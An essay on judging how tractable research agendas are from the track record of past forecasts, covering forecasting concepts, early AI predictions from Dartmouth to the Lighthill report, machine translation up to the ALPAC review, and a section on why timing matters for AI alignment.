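# Judging how tractable a research agenda is from the track record of past estimates

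## What it means to call a research agenda tractable

A research agenda is a line of work with a stated goal and a favoured approach, which several people pursue over a number of years. Examples include the attempt to build a nuclear fusion power station and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and computations. People have to decide whether to join or fund such work long before anyone knows how hard it will be. A doctoral student commits four or five years to it, and a foundation commits a budget. To judge the difficulty in advance, they can study the problem itself and how earlier guesses of the same kind turned out.

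The usual formal definition of tractability comes from philanthropy. Around 2013, Holden Karnofsky at GiveWell Labs developed a framework for comparing causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness, and in late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form. His version, described in the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, defines tractability as the percentage of a problem solved divided by the percentage increase in resources. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (Kwa, 2022) restates this as the share of the problem that doubling resources would solve on average, and takes 10 percent per doubling as a baseline.

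"Percentage solved" is a reasonable measure for a problem like extreme poverty, where each step forward is worth about as much as the last. It works badly for a mathematical proof, because 99 of the 100 necessary steps may be worth very little until someone finds the last one. finm (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, calls such problems all-or-nothing and recommends directly estimating the chance that extra effort makes the difference. Many research agendas are partly like this, so the useful definition of tractability is how much a given amount of further work raises the chance of reaching the goal. An agenda with a 10 percent chance of success on its present budget and a 30 percent chance on twice the budget is fairly tractable. An agenda with an 80 percent chance on either budget is more likely to succeed, but doubling its budget doesn't raise that chance.

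### Five questions inside one estimate

People often estimate the difficulty of a research agenda as a single number of years. That number combines the answers to five questions: whether anyone can reach the goal, whether this approach will reach it, how much work it will take, when that work will be finished, and what funding is assumed.

Suppose that in 2000 a laboratory proposes to detect early lung cancer from a patient's breath, with a chip coated in chemical sensors. Its director forecasts that the work will take twenty researchers ten years, but the funder pays for only ten researchers. The sensors turn out to drift in humid air, and nobody finds a fix. In 2012 an unrelated group builds a reliable breath test around a miniature mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts molecules by weight. The accuracy of the forecast depends on whether we judge it by the chip or by any reliable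 breath test, and on whether we allow for the missing researchers.

| Question | Assumption behind "ten years" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone reach the goal? | Yes | Yes |
| Will this approach reach it? | Yes, with sensor chips | No, another method did |
| How much work? | 200 person-years | 60 by the other method, unknown for the chip |
| By what date? | 2010 | 2012 |
| On what funding? | Twenty researchers | Ten researchers |

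A funder who backed the chip because of this forecast got nothing, yet anyone who checks only the date will count the forecast as good, since it was off by two years over a decade. The opposite can also happen. If the chip had needed exactly 200 person-years, ten researchers would have finished it in 2020, and the director would have missed the date by a decade despite judging the difficulty perfectly.

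The funding assumption also affects how much a missed date counts against a plan. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, treat a plan as a prediction that the goal will follow if someone carries the plan out. With half the researchers, nobody carried out the director's plan, so the missed date is weak evidence against it. Few agendas receive all the money their leaders ask for, so nearly everyone who falls behind can blame a lack of funding. That explanation deserves much more weight if the forecaster stated the funding condition beforehand than if they first mentioned it after the deadline.

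A research agenda can be intractable because its goal is impossible or because no one knows how to approach it. Kwa's example is teleportation. The laws of physics might forbid it, or they might allow it but present-day physicists have no idea where to begin. Tractability is close to zero in both cases, but a proof of impossibility ends the work, while the lack of an approach may justify research in a neighbouring field that could supply one. Kwa thinks such an indirect path is unlikely to succeed.

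### Forecasts, goals, promises and pitches

A date in an old document may not be the date its writer expected. McConnell's *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation* distinguishes estimates, which predict how long a project will take or what it will cost, from targets, which describe outcomes the business wants, and commitments, which are promises to deliver something specific by a certain date. McConnell observes that executives who ask for an "estimate" often want a commitment or a plan to meet a target. The same distinctions apply to research, where the plainer words are forecast, goal and promise. Research also has funding pitches, whose writers have a reason to name the earliest date that reviewers will believe.

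In autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a goal of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes him as adding, "We may totally fail at this goal". According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company met the September date. That result is much better evidence about the pace of AI research than about Altman's judgement as a forecaster, because he could have said "may totally fail" whether he expected a 20 percent or a 90 percent chance of success.

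Older records mix the categories. On Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, Mark Palko began collecting technical problems whose difficulty people around 1970 had underestimated, under the title *We're putting together a list of big, high profile goals*. One entry is the Artificial Heart Program, which the US National Institutes of Health started in 1964, aiming to put an artificial heart into a human by the end of the decade. Palko counts this as a missed target, which may well be fair, but an agency's aim is poor evidence of what its scientists thought likely.

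Readers can misunderstand even a genuine forecast if they aren't told what kind of estimate it is. Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold surveyed software companies and measured how far projects overran the effort that the companies had thought most likely. A newspaper reported the result without explaining that this was the baseline, and a public debate followed over whether such a high figure was believable. Budgets typically include a buffer on top of the most likely effort. If a manager thinks a project will most likely take 1,000 hours, budgets 1,300 and uses 1,200, the project overruns the estimate by 20 percent but comes in under budget.

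### The inside view and the outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. *Beware the 'inside view'* recounts that after about a year, the members privately wrote down how long a finished draft would take. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years, but the book took eight. After collecting the estimates, Kahneman asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared. Fox replied that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest, as far as he could recall, had taken seven to ten years.

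Most of the vocabulary for judging estimates fits this episode:

- The inside view is an estimate built from the details of the plan at hand. The team had an outline and knew how long two chapters had taken.
- The outside view is an estimate taken from how similar efforts turned out, as in Fox's reply.
- The reference class is the set of past efforts that a forecaster chooses as similar, here the other curriculum teams.
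- The base rate is how often, or how fast, members of the reference class succeeded: about 60 percent, in seven to ten years.
- The overrun ratio is the time a goal took divided by the time forecast for it, here eight years over two, or 4. While a goal remains unmet the ratio is only a lower bound. The invented sensor chip, due in ten years and still not working after 26, stands at 2.6 and rising.

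Fox's written estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. Fox knew how other teams had fared, but that knowledge did not help until someone asked for it. This is an example of the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own project to take less time than similar past projects did. Psychologists have since studied it in experiments. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) links over-optimistic forecasts to a habit of treating each problem as unique. Kahneman does not offer the textbook project as proof, and calls it a fluke that Fox's figures came so close to the outcome. The general case for the outside view is that a well-chosen reference class gives a roughly correct estimate.

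The hard part in research is choosing a good reference class. Cotton-Barratt points out that proofreading has one because pages are much alike and the variations average out over a long book. A question that nobody has answered has no such set of similar cases. Armstrong and colleagues add that forecasters rarely justify their groupings. For example, someone may notice that transistor counts, hard drives and network capacity have all grown exponentially, put AI in the same category, and conclude that AI must grow exponentially too. The same method would give a different answer with a different grouping.

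Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives each of a hundred events a 70 percent chance is well calibrated if about seventy of them occur. Good calibration is only a modest achievement by itself. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) notes that anyone can be well calibrated by giving 50 percent odds on tosses of a fair coin.

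### When a past estimate counts as evidence

An old estimate is useful only if the forecaster really made it, and made it before the outcome was known. Memory and second-hand quotations are poor substitutes for a document from the time. A 1970 magazine article attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky a forecast that a machine would have average human intelligence in "three to eight years". It became one of the best-known failed forecasts in AI, but when Muehlhauser (2016) traced the sources for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, he found that Minsky had denied saying it.

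The estimate also needs a date and an outcome that someone can check. Muehlhauser's 2019 study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy includes forecasts that do and don't meet this standard. One from 1972 was that the concentration of carbon dioxide would be 380 parts per million by 2000, which a reader can compare with the measurements. Another, from 1964, was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and nobody can score it without deciding what accuracy counts as reliable. Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to check. Researchers who tried to check a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000 found two sources, neither with figures for that exact year.

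Research goals often resemble the weather example. "Understanding" a neural network could mean many things, and a scorer has to choose one. Armstrong and colleagues advise extracting the most reasonable testable version of a claim, and warn against stretching an opponent's claim while narrowing one's own. A stated confidence level also helps, because being right half the time is a poor result for someone who claimed 90 percent confidence but about what we should expect from someone who claimed 50 percent.

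How a reader came across an estimate matters as much as its wording. Muehlhauser observes that people who doubt long-range forecasting list famous failures, while people who believe in it list forecasts that look prescient. Palko's collection deliberately gathers goals that proved harder than expected, so its failure rate doesn't indicate how often goals fail in general. Readers of the blog replied with counterexamples, including the growth in farm yields and the fifty-year run of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

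Timing produces a less obvious bias. A forecast of success by 2060 cannot yet have failed, so any sample of failed forecasts leaves out the cautious ones. An earlier analysis by Armstrong and Sotala found that failed AI predictions resembled the full set, and inferred that recent predictions were probably flawed in similar ways. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects to that analysis on grounds of selection bias. The safest remedy is to choose the sample before looking at the results, for instance by taking every project an agency funded in a given year.

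### Why the date matters so much for AI alignment

Fusion power would still be worth having if it arrived twenty years late, but AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend, may have a deadline. Many alignment researchers believe that a method must be ready before AI reaches some level of capability, because a failure beyond that point could be impossible to correct. On this view, an agenda certain to succeed in thirty years would still fail if dangerous systems arrived in ten. Other researchers expect to fix problems as they appear, which would make the deadline less strict.

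Some estimates of the time left are shorter than that. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent, though he doesn't claim precision. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he writes that the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. OpenAI still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but concedes that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

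Automation also makes it harder to infer a date from an amount of work. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. The company cautions that research as a whole will probably not speed up as much as such figures suggest. Still, work that would have taken thirty years at the pace of 2020 might now take less time. The same agents also speed up the development of more capable AI, which brings the deadline closer, so whether the work is finished in time depends on which effect is larger.

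People are already acting on their judgements of how tractable alignment is. In a strategy update, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that long worked on the technical problem, said it considers it "very unlikely" that the field will progress quickly enough. It has turned to informing policymakers and the public, and MIRI (2024) calls for an international effort by governments to suspend frontier AI research. MIRI's forecast is about the speed of progress and leaves open whether alignment is solvable in principle.

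People who think the risk from AI is high can still disagree about whether alignment is tractable. In an August 2026 debate, written up in *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky described the alignment of superhuman systems as "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions". Irving, who thinks there is a 50% chance of catastrophe, signalled strong disagreement. Herd and cousin_it (2026), in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, frame the practical choice as whether to put money and effort into alignment or into slowing AI down. A slowdown would also give every alignment agenda more time.

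In most fields a funder can start small and watch for milestones, which are results that researchers name in advance to check whether the agenda is on course. The funder can also set a stopping rule, a condition fixed in advance under which the work ends or shrinks. Alignment researchers cannot yet test their methods on the systems that worry them most, so their milestones rely on proxy tasks, measurable tasks on present systems that stand in for the real goal. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the alignment researcher Jan Leike, who describes current work as alignment "on easy mode" because today's models "aren't really superhuman yet".

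How strongly success on a proxy task predicts later success depends on how hard the problem is. Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* uses a graph by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah that ranks how hard alignment might be. At the easy end, developers only need to train away misbehaviour they can readily detect, so success on present models is good evidence of success later. If alignment is harder, the same results are weaker evidence, and a funder who sees them does not know how hard it is.

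## Early artificial intelligence: forecasts from 1955 to the 1970s

The founders of artificial intelligence also had to judge how tractable a hard goal was from their success on easier tasks. By 1957 their programs had proved theorems in logic and played a fair game of draughts, and several founders concluded that machines would match the human mind within a few decades. Enough time has passed to date some of the outcomes.

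### What the founders forecast

In August 1955 four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund ten people for two months of work at Dartmouth College. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. It listed seven topics, including language, networks of artificial neurons and self-improvement, and forecast that a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of the problems in a summer. The foundation paid, and according to UMBC (2025) the workshop ran for eight weeks in 1956. Fifty years later, McCarthy said it had disappointed him because "AI is harder than we thought" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2016).

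The boldest dates came from Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, and his collaborator Allen Newell. In November 1957 Simon gave a banquet address, written with Newell, to American specialists in operations research, the use of mathematics to plan industrial and military operations. The printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), contains four forecasts for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

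Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) dates the chess result to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov over six games. That took forty years instead of the predicted ten, an overrun ratio of 4. Nobody can date the fulfillment of the music forecast, because critics would disagree about whether it has been met. Simon told the same audience that a competent judge already found the compositions of ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, aesthetically interesting.

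The mathematician I. J. Good kept revising his dates. In 1959 he thought it more likely than not that someone would build a really useful artificial brain within a century. If so, he guessed it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when machines would set off explosive growth in science, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, in about 1994, plus or minus ten years. Good deserves credit for giving ranges, but they were much too narrow.

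Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth proposers, was vaguer. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime. He died in 2016, but the word "may" makes the forecast impossible to score. He made a firmer forecast in 1967, writing that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm".

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome | Overrun ratio |
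|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer is world chess champion (Simon and Newell) | 1957 | 1967 | 1997 | 4 |
| Computer finds an important new theorem (Simon and Newell) | 1957 | 1967 | By 2026 at the latest | At most 6.9 |
| Machines can do any work a man can do (Simon) | 1960 | 1980 | Unmet in 2026 | At least 3.3 |
| Few parts of intellect beyond machines (Minsky) | 1967 | About 1997, if a generation is 30 years | Arguably met by 2026 | About 2 |
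| Ultraintelligent machine (Good) | 1970 | 1994 | Unmet in 2026 | At least 2.3 |

People remember these forecasts largely because they failed, so the ratios say little about how far a typical forecast of the period was out.

By late 2026, the founders' goals look much more reasonable than the dates they predicted for achieving them. General-purpose AI systems converse, translate, and often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

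### Two famous quotations and a survey

In 1960 Simon forecast that machines would within twenty years be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser read the original and doubts that Simon was forecasting human-level AI, because the surrounding passage is about comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should specialise in what it does relatively well. Simon expected people to keep jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and some face-to-face services.

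Comparative advantage explains why people might keep jobs that machines could also do, but it doesn't change Simon's technical claim, which was wrong about 1980. The order in which he expected machines to master different kinds of work has held up better than his date, since machines in 2026 are much stronger at mathematics and programming than at manual work on a building site.

The other quotation, which Minsky denied, is a forecast of a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. It comes from an article Brad Darrach wrote for *Life* magazine in November 1970 about a robot named Shakey. Darrach misspelt the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bertram Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said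 many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

Minsky later said that in those days he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981. Minsky's 1967 statement is more reliable evidence than either the magazine or his later recollection, and it shows that he was optimistic.

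The best-known forecasters may not have been typical. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to the field. According to Muehlhauser, 27 percent expected computers to show adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent chose 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent chose more than 50 years. The most optimistic group was wrong. The middle group's range ended in 2022, when the best programs still lacked many ordinary human abilities, so the most cautious group did best.

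The poll came after more than a decade of setbacks, so it can't show what most researchers believed in 1957. Their publications don't help much either. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI papers contain nothing about how fast the field would advance, and he suggests that doubters had less reason than optimists to write down their views.

### Why early success misled the forecasters

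In the 1957 address, Simon distinguished well-structured problems from ill-structured ones. Well-structured problems have an explicit, numerical form and a known method of solution. In ill-structured problems, the goal may be vague or the material may be words, as when an executive drafts a sick leave policy. Simon believed that computers had begun to solve ill-structured problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow a search. His examples were a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that proved theorems, one that designed standard electric motors, and a few that played games or composed music. He warned that successful examples were "still very few".

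Most of these tasks had exact rules and a clear test of success, which made them a poor sample of the things people think about. Researchers had naturally begun with tasks that looked programmable. Simon (1973) still argued that there was "no real boundary" between these problems and less well-defined ones, and no reason to expect AI to need new kinds of process.

The Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon wrote with J. C. Shaw, used heuristics to prove 38 of 52 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that Hao Wang later wrote a program that proved all 52 in under five minutes without heuristics. The theorems were therefore easy for a computer, and a program's success in proving them was weak evidence that heuristics could explain human thought.

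Chess served as what we would now call a proxy task. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, quoted by Muehlhauser, recalled the pioneers believing that anyone who got to the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour. The pioneers might have doubted this, since many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and many brilliant people play mediocre chess. Deep Blue eventually won at chess but could do nothing else.

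Methods that worked in small demonstrations also failed on larger problems. The usual reason was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. If every chess position offers 30 moves, a program that looks four moves ahead has 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences to consider, and one that looks eight moves ahead has about 656 billion. A computer a thousand times faster can look only two moves further in the same time.

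Programmers could limit the combinatorial explosion by supplying knowledge about the task. Michie's best example is DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. For one amine, 14.7 million structures fitted the formula. Rules about stability, together with data from a mass spectrometer, cut these to 1.3 million, and one further measurement left a single candidate. But knowledge of amines doesn't help a program play chess or understand English, so each new subject needed its own programming.

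The founders also judged how hard a task would be for a computer by how hard people find it. Computers could already do long calculations, which people find hard, so understanding a sentence or picking up a cup seemed easy. Michie explained the mistake by observing that "Every man is a Grandmaster" at moving around and handling objects. We have practised these skills for most of our waking lives and no longer notice how complicated they are. He recommended robotics research as a quick cure for the illusion.

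### Dreyfus's criticism

Hubert Dreyfus came to the subject through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation. Brey (2001) recounts that RAND recruited Hubert as a philosophical consultant to evaluate its new AI programme, which Newell and Simon headed. He reviewed work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and described a pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty.

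Dreyfus compared the field's idea of progress to that of a man who climbs a tree and believes he is on his way to the moon. His evidence on chess was embarrassing for the field. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos had beaten a beginner on a reduced board. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 35 moves, and Dreyfus found no improvement in it since. He also collected forecasts whose deadlines had passed. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in geometry, had written in 1960 that few experts would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Edwin Reifler had expected in 1957 that a device would read a whole page at a glance in about two years, but in 1963 Anthony Oettinger still foresaw machines that could read only very uniform print.

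Dreyfus explained the pattern by three human abilities that he thought programs lacked. People notice what matters without examining every possibility, as when a chess player immediately sees an undefended rook. They can also tell a problem's essential features from its accidental ones, and use context to cope with ambiguity. He argued that computers could do without these abilities in rote association and in simple formal problems such as noughts and crosses, but would make only a little progress in chess and advanced mathematics and none in ordinary language. He concluded that the boundary of what digital computers could do "is near" and that real intelligence would need a different kind of machine.

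In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) replied from MIT that a computer had beaten Dreyfus at chess while his paper was in press. Papert's more serious objection was that Dreyfus took the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. He added that Dreyfus never asked what a computer with a million times the capacity might do. That was a good question, given how much hardware later improved. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times faster than the IBM 704, which ran some of the early chess programs.

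Dreyfus was right that the methods of 1965 would not lead to general intelligence, and his account of why language was hard has held up well. But he mistook the limits of those methods for limits of digital computers. In a later essay, Dreyfus and Dreyfus contrasted researchers who relied on logic and problem solving with a rival school that simulated neurons and relied on learning and statistics. The rival school lost most of its funding after 1969, but today's AI descends from it and runs on digital hardware.

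### The Lighthill report

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and its chairman asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, for an outsider's opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and corresponding with researchers. His survey opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which also contains replies from people closer to the field.

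Lighthill divided AI into practical automation, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and a "bridge" between them, which meant building robots and general problem-solving programs. He found respectable but disappointing progress in automation and brain modelling, and very little in the bridge. Programs worked when they contained detailed knowledge of a narrow subject, while general methods failed because of the combinatorial explosion. The best chess programs played like experienced amateurs at an English county club. Enormous sums had gone into machine translation, as a US review had found in 1966. Handwriting recognition seemed "completely out of reach".

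Able scientists were still optimistic in 1972. They wrote to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He preferred the view that general systems able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge were unrealistic in the twentieth century, and he refused to speculate about anything later.

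He was right to disagree with his correspondents on that question. He also correctly predicted that the next useful programs would be specialised. By 1986 one such program, which configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. But he was wrong to expect AI to split into separate fields, each attached to its own application. A single system can now read handwriting, transcribe ordinary speech, write programs and answer questions about chemistry.

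Critics at the time objected to both Lighthill's method and his categories. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, noted that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and cited no specific papers. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that the work Lighthill called a bridge was basic research with its own aim of finding the general principles behind intelligent behaviour.

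The British academic establishment, including the funding council, lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Lighthill's forecast did not by itself justify that reaction. Some basic research can still be worth funding when its goal is more than 25 years away, depending on what the money would buy in the meantime, and Lighthill made no costed recommendations about that.

### Whom to believe: Dartmouth or Dreyfus?

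Armstrong and colleagues conclude that, by all reasonable measures, the Dartmouth predictions should have been much more reliable than those of Dreyfus, but Dreyfus's proved more reliable. The Dartmouth proposers included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who had helped design IBM's 701 computer. They had divided the problem into parts and had a record of turning complicated problems into simple models that worked. Dreyfus had no background in computing and compared its practitioners to alchemists.

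That is a fair account of how things looked in 1955, but Dreyfus wrote ten years later. By then the dates in Gelernter's and Reifler's forecasts had passed, so anyone could check whether the machines existed without having to weigh Dreyfus's credentials against Minsky's.

The proposers' expertise was also poorly suited to setting dates. Armstrong and colleagues reproduce a list of conditions under which experts judge well, including repetitive tasks and available feedback. The Dartmouth group got constant feedback on whether a program ran but none on how long it takes to build a mind, so on this criterion their optimism deserved little trust even in 1955.

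Experts also disagreed with each other. In 1961 Shannon said that translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer from any then in use. Muehlhauser thinks he would probably have come close to Shannon's position after forty hours of serious study in the 1960s, but might have come to share the optimists' enthusiasm after fifteen hours spent mostly with them. He concedes that he cannot know this, because he already knew the outcome when he read the old arguments.

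In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues could still describe the Dartmouth tasks as uncompleted. As of 2026, machines use language, solve problems once reserved for people and help to develop their own successors. Dreyfus was a much better guide to the thirty years after 1965, but the Dartmouth conjecture has held up far better than the limit he set on what digital computers could ever do.

### What a careful reader could have known in 1957

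Simon based his ten-year dates on the recent programs and the speed of research. The chess work offered little support for a forecast of a world champion. In 1955 Newell had judged the proposed mechanisms so complicated that nobody could predict whether they would work. Two years later, the best results were the victory over a beginner at Los Alamos and two passable amateur games by another program. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes the recollection of someone who had seen articles about Newell, Shaw and Simon's program and laughed at the forecast because he "knew too much about chess". This is only a memory, but the published results justified his doubt.

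Hardware was another reason for caution. The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, while Shannon estimated that the brain had about ten billion neurons. Anyone who expected such machines to think had to assume that most of the brain's activity was unnecessary for thought. Armstrong and colleagues say that this assumption was neither obviously wrong nor obviously right at the time. The Dartmouth proposers had considered the limits of the hardware and decided that the main obstacle was a lack of good programs.

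In 1957 there were no earlier AI forecasts to score, and the best-known studies of how badly experts predict came decades later. Readers who had good reason to doubt Simon's dates therefore had no good way to estimate better ones.

However, people did not need special knowledge to doubt the forecasts. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that the IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he had no expertise in computers, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. Asking the same question in 1957 would have shown how little evidence there was for a forecast of ten years rather than forty. An honest answer might have resembled the one McCarthy gave a reporter in 1977, "five to 500 years", which would have been hard to fault but of little use to a funder.

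## Machine translation: from the 1954 demonstration to working systems

Unlike chess and theorem proving, machine translation had a customer: the US government, which wanted to read Soviet science. From the mid-1950s, its agencies paid for research into translation by computer, and after a decade they asked for an assessment of the results. The assessment included a measured comparison between machines and people doing the same job, which the other early AI forecasts lack.

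### The demonstration of January 1954

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences onto punched cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. Leon Dostert, director of Georgetown University's language institute, ran the project with IBM. The linguist Paul Garvin worked out the rules and Peter Sheridan wrote the program. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* reconstructs the system from press reports and the developers' accounts.

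The system had six rules and a dictionary of 250 entries, which included whole words, stems and endings. Dostert and Garvin picked a little over 60 sentences and limited the dictionary to the vocabulary they needed. Most were short statements about organic chemistry, such as "They obtain dynamite from nitroglycerine", and about a dozen covered general topics. No entry had more than two English equivalents. Numerical codes attached to the entries determined which one the program printed.

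The Russian stem *ugl-*, for example, can mean "coal" or "angle". A rule chose between them by checking the code on the next item. The ending *-a* carried a code that selected "angle", while *uglya* was translated as "coal". This rule reflected a real difference between two Russian words, but others worked only for the chosen sentences. The program translated the verb *yavlyayetsya* as "appears" or "constitutes" according to a code on the word before it. Garvin gave "Vladimir" the code for "appears" and "law" the code for "constitutes", so the program would use "appears" after "Vladimir" even when "constitutes" was correct.

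Dostert forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" electronic translation in important areas of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact". He guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. He called the system a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flight. He warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English one out at the other.

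The demonstration showed for the first time that a commercial computer could run a translation program, but it was very weak evidence for the forecast. None of the sentences was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause, and the rules rarely looked more than a word or two away. Since the developers had fitted the dictionary to the sentences, the demonstration was almost certain to succeed, however hard translation was in general. A better test would have used sentences that somebody else had chosen. IBM did warn in its press release that even this fragment of two languages took two and a half times as many instructions as simulating the flight of a guided missile, but few reporters repeated the warning.

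The Georgetown researchers spent a few months examining the 1954 coding and then abandoned it. By then the demonstration had brought in money. The Central Intelligence Agency, working through the National Science Foundation, gave Georgetown about $400,000 over three years and later nearly $1.5 million. Hutchins thinks attracting funds probably mattered more to Dostert than the experiment itself, so Dostert's forecast was at least partly a funding pitch.

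### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

In 1951 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology appointed Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician, to survey the prospects for machine translation. By the end of the decade he was the field's best-known critic. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) based his argument on the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a short story in which a boy named John looks for his toy box and finds it.

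"Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children, and many languages use different words for the two. Grammar doesn't settle the choice, because both meanings are nouns that fit the sentence. A list of associated words doesn't settle it either. A program that links "pen" with "inkstand" would correctly translate "The pen was in the inkstand" but mistranslate "The inkstand was in the pen". Readers of "The box was in the pen" choose the playpen because they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen, a fact that no dictionary or program of the time contained.

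Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that they could supply the machine with such knowledge. He answered that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". People know an unlimited number of facts, because they can infer new ones whenever they need them. Anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, and fewer than nine, ten, eleven and so on. Nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences in the situations where a person would.

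He conceded that such sentences might be rare, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But as long as they sometimes occurred, anyone who promised human quality would need a human editor to check the output. He therefore wanted the field to aim for partly automatic translation, which he thought was achievable.

Bar-Hillel also warned against measuring progress by the share of ambiguity that a program removes. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four, only 81 renderings remain. The program seems nearly finished because it has eliminated more than 99 percent of the renderings, but the four remaining words are the hardest. He expected those to take many times the effort of the rest, and estimated that the methods of 1960 left at least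 five or six ambiguous words in an average sentence.

Oettinger (1963), who had worked on machine translation at Harvard, broadly agreed with this critique. Bar-Hillel later went further. In 1960 he had mostly written about "the foreseeable future", although he also claimed that no "imaginable" program could handle the pen example. Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts.

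### What ALPAC measured

In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the agencies funding the research. Its chairman was John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had asked Minsky in 1961 how long he would have to wait for a machine that read handwriting. Oettinger was also a member. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) compared machine translation from Russian with the human translation services the government already used.

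| Measure | Machine translation | Human translation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per 1,000 Russian words | $36, including human editing | $21.60 to $40 |
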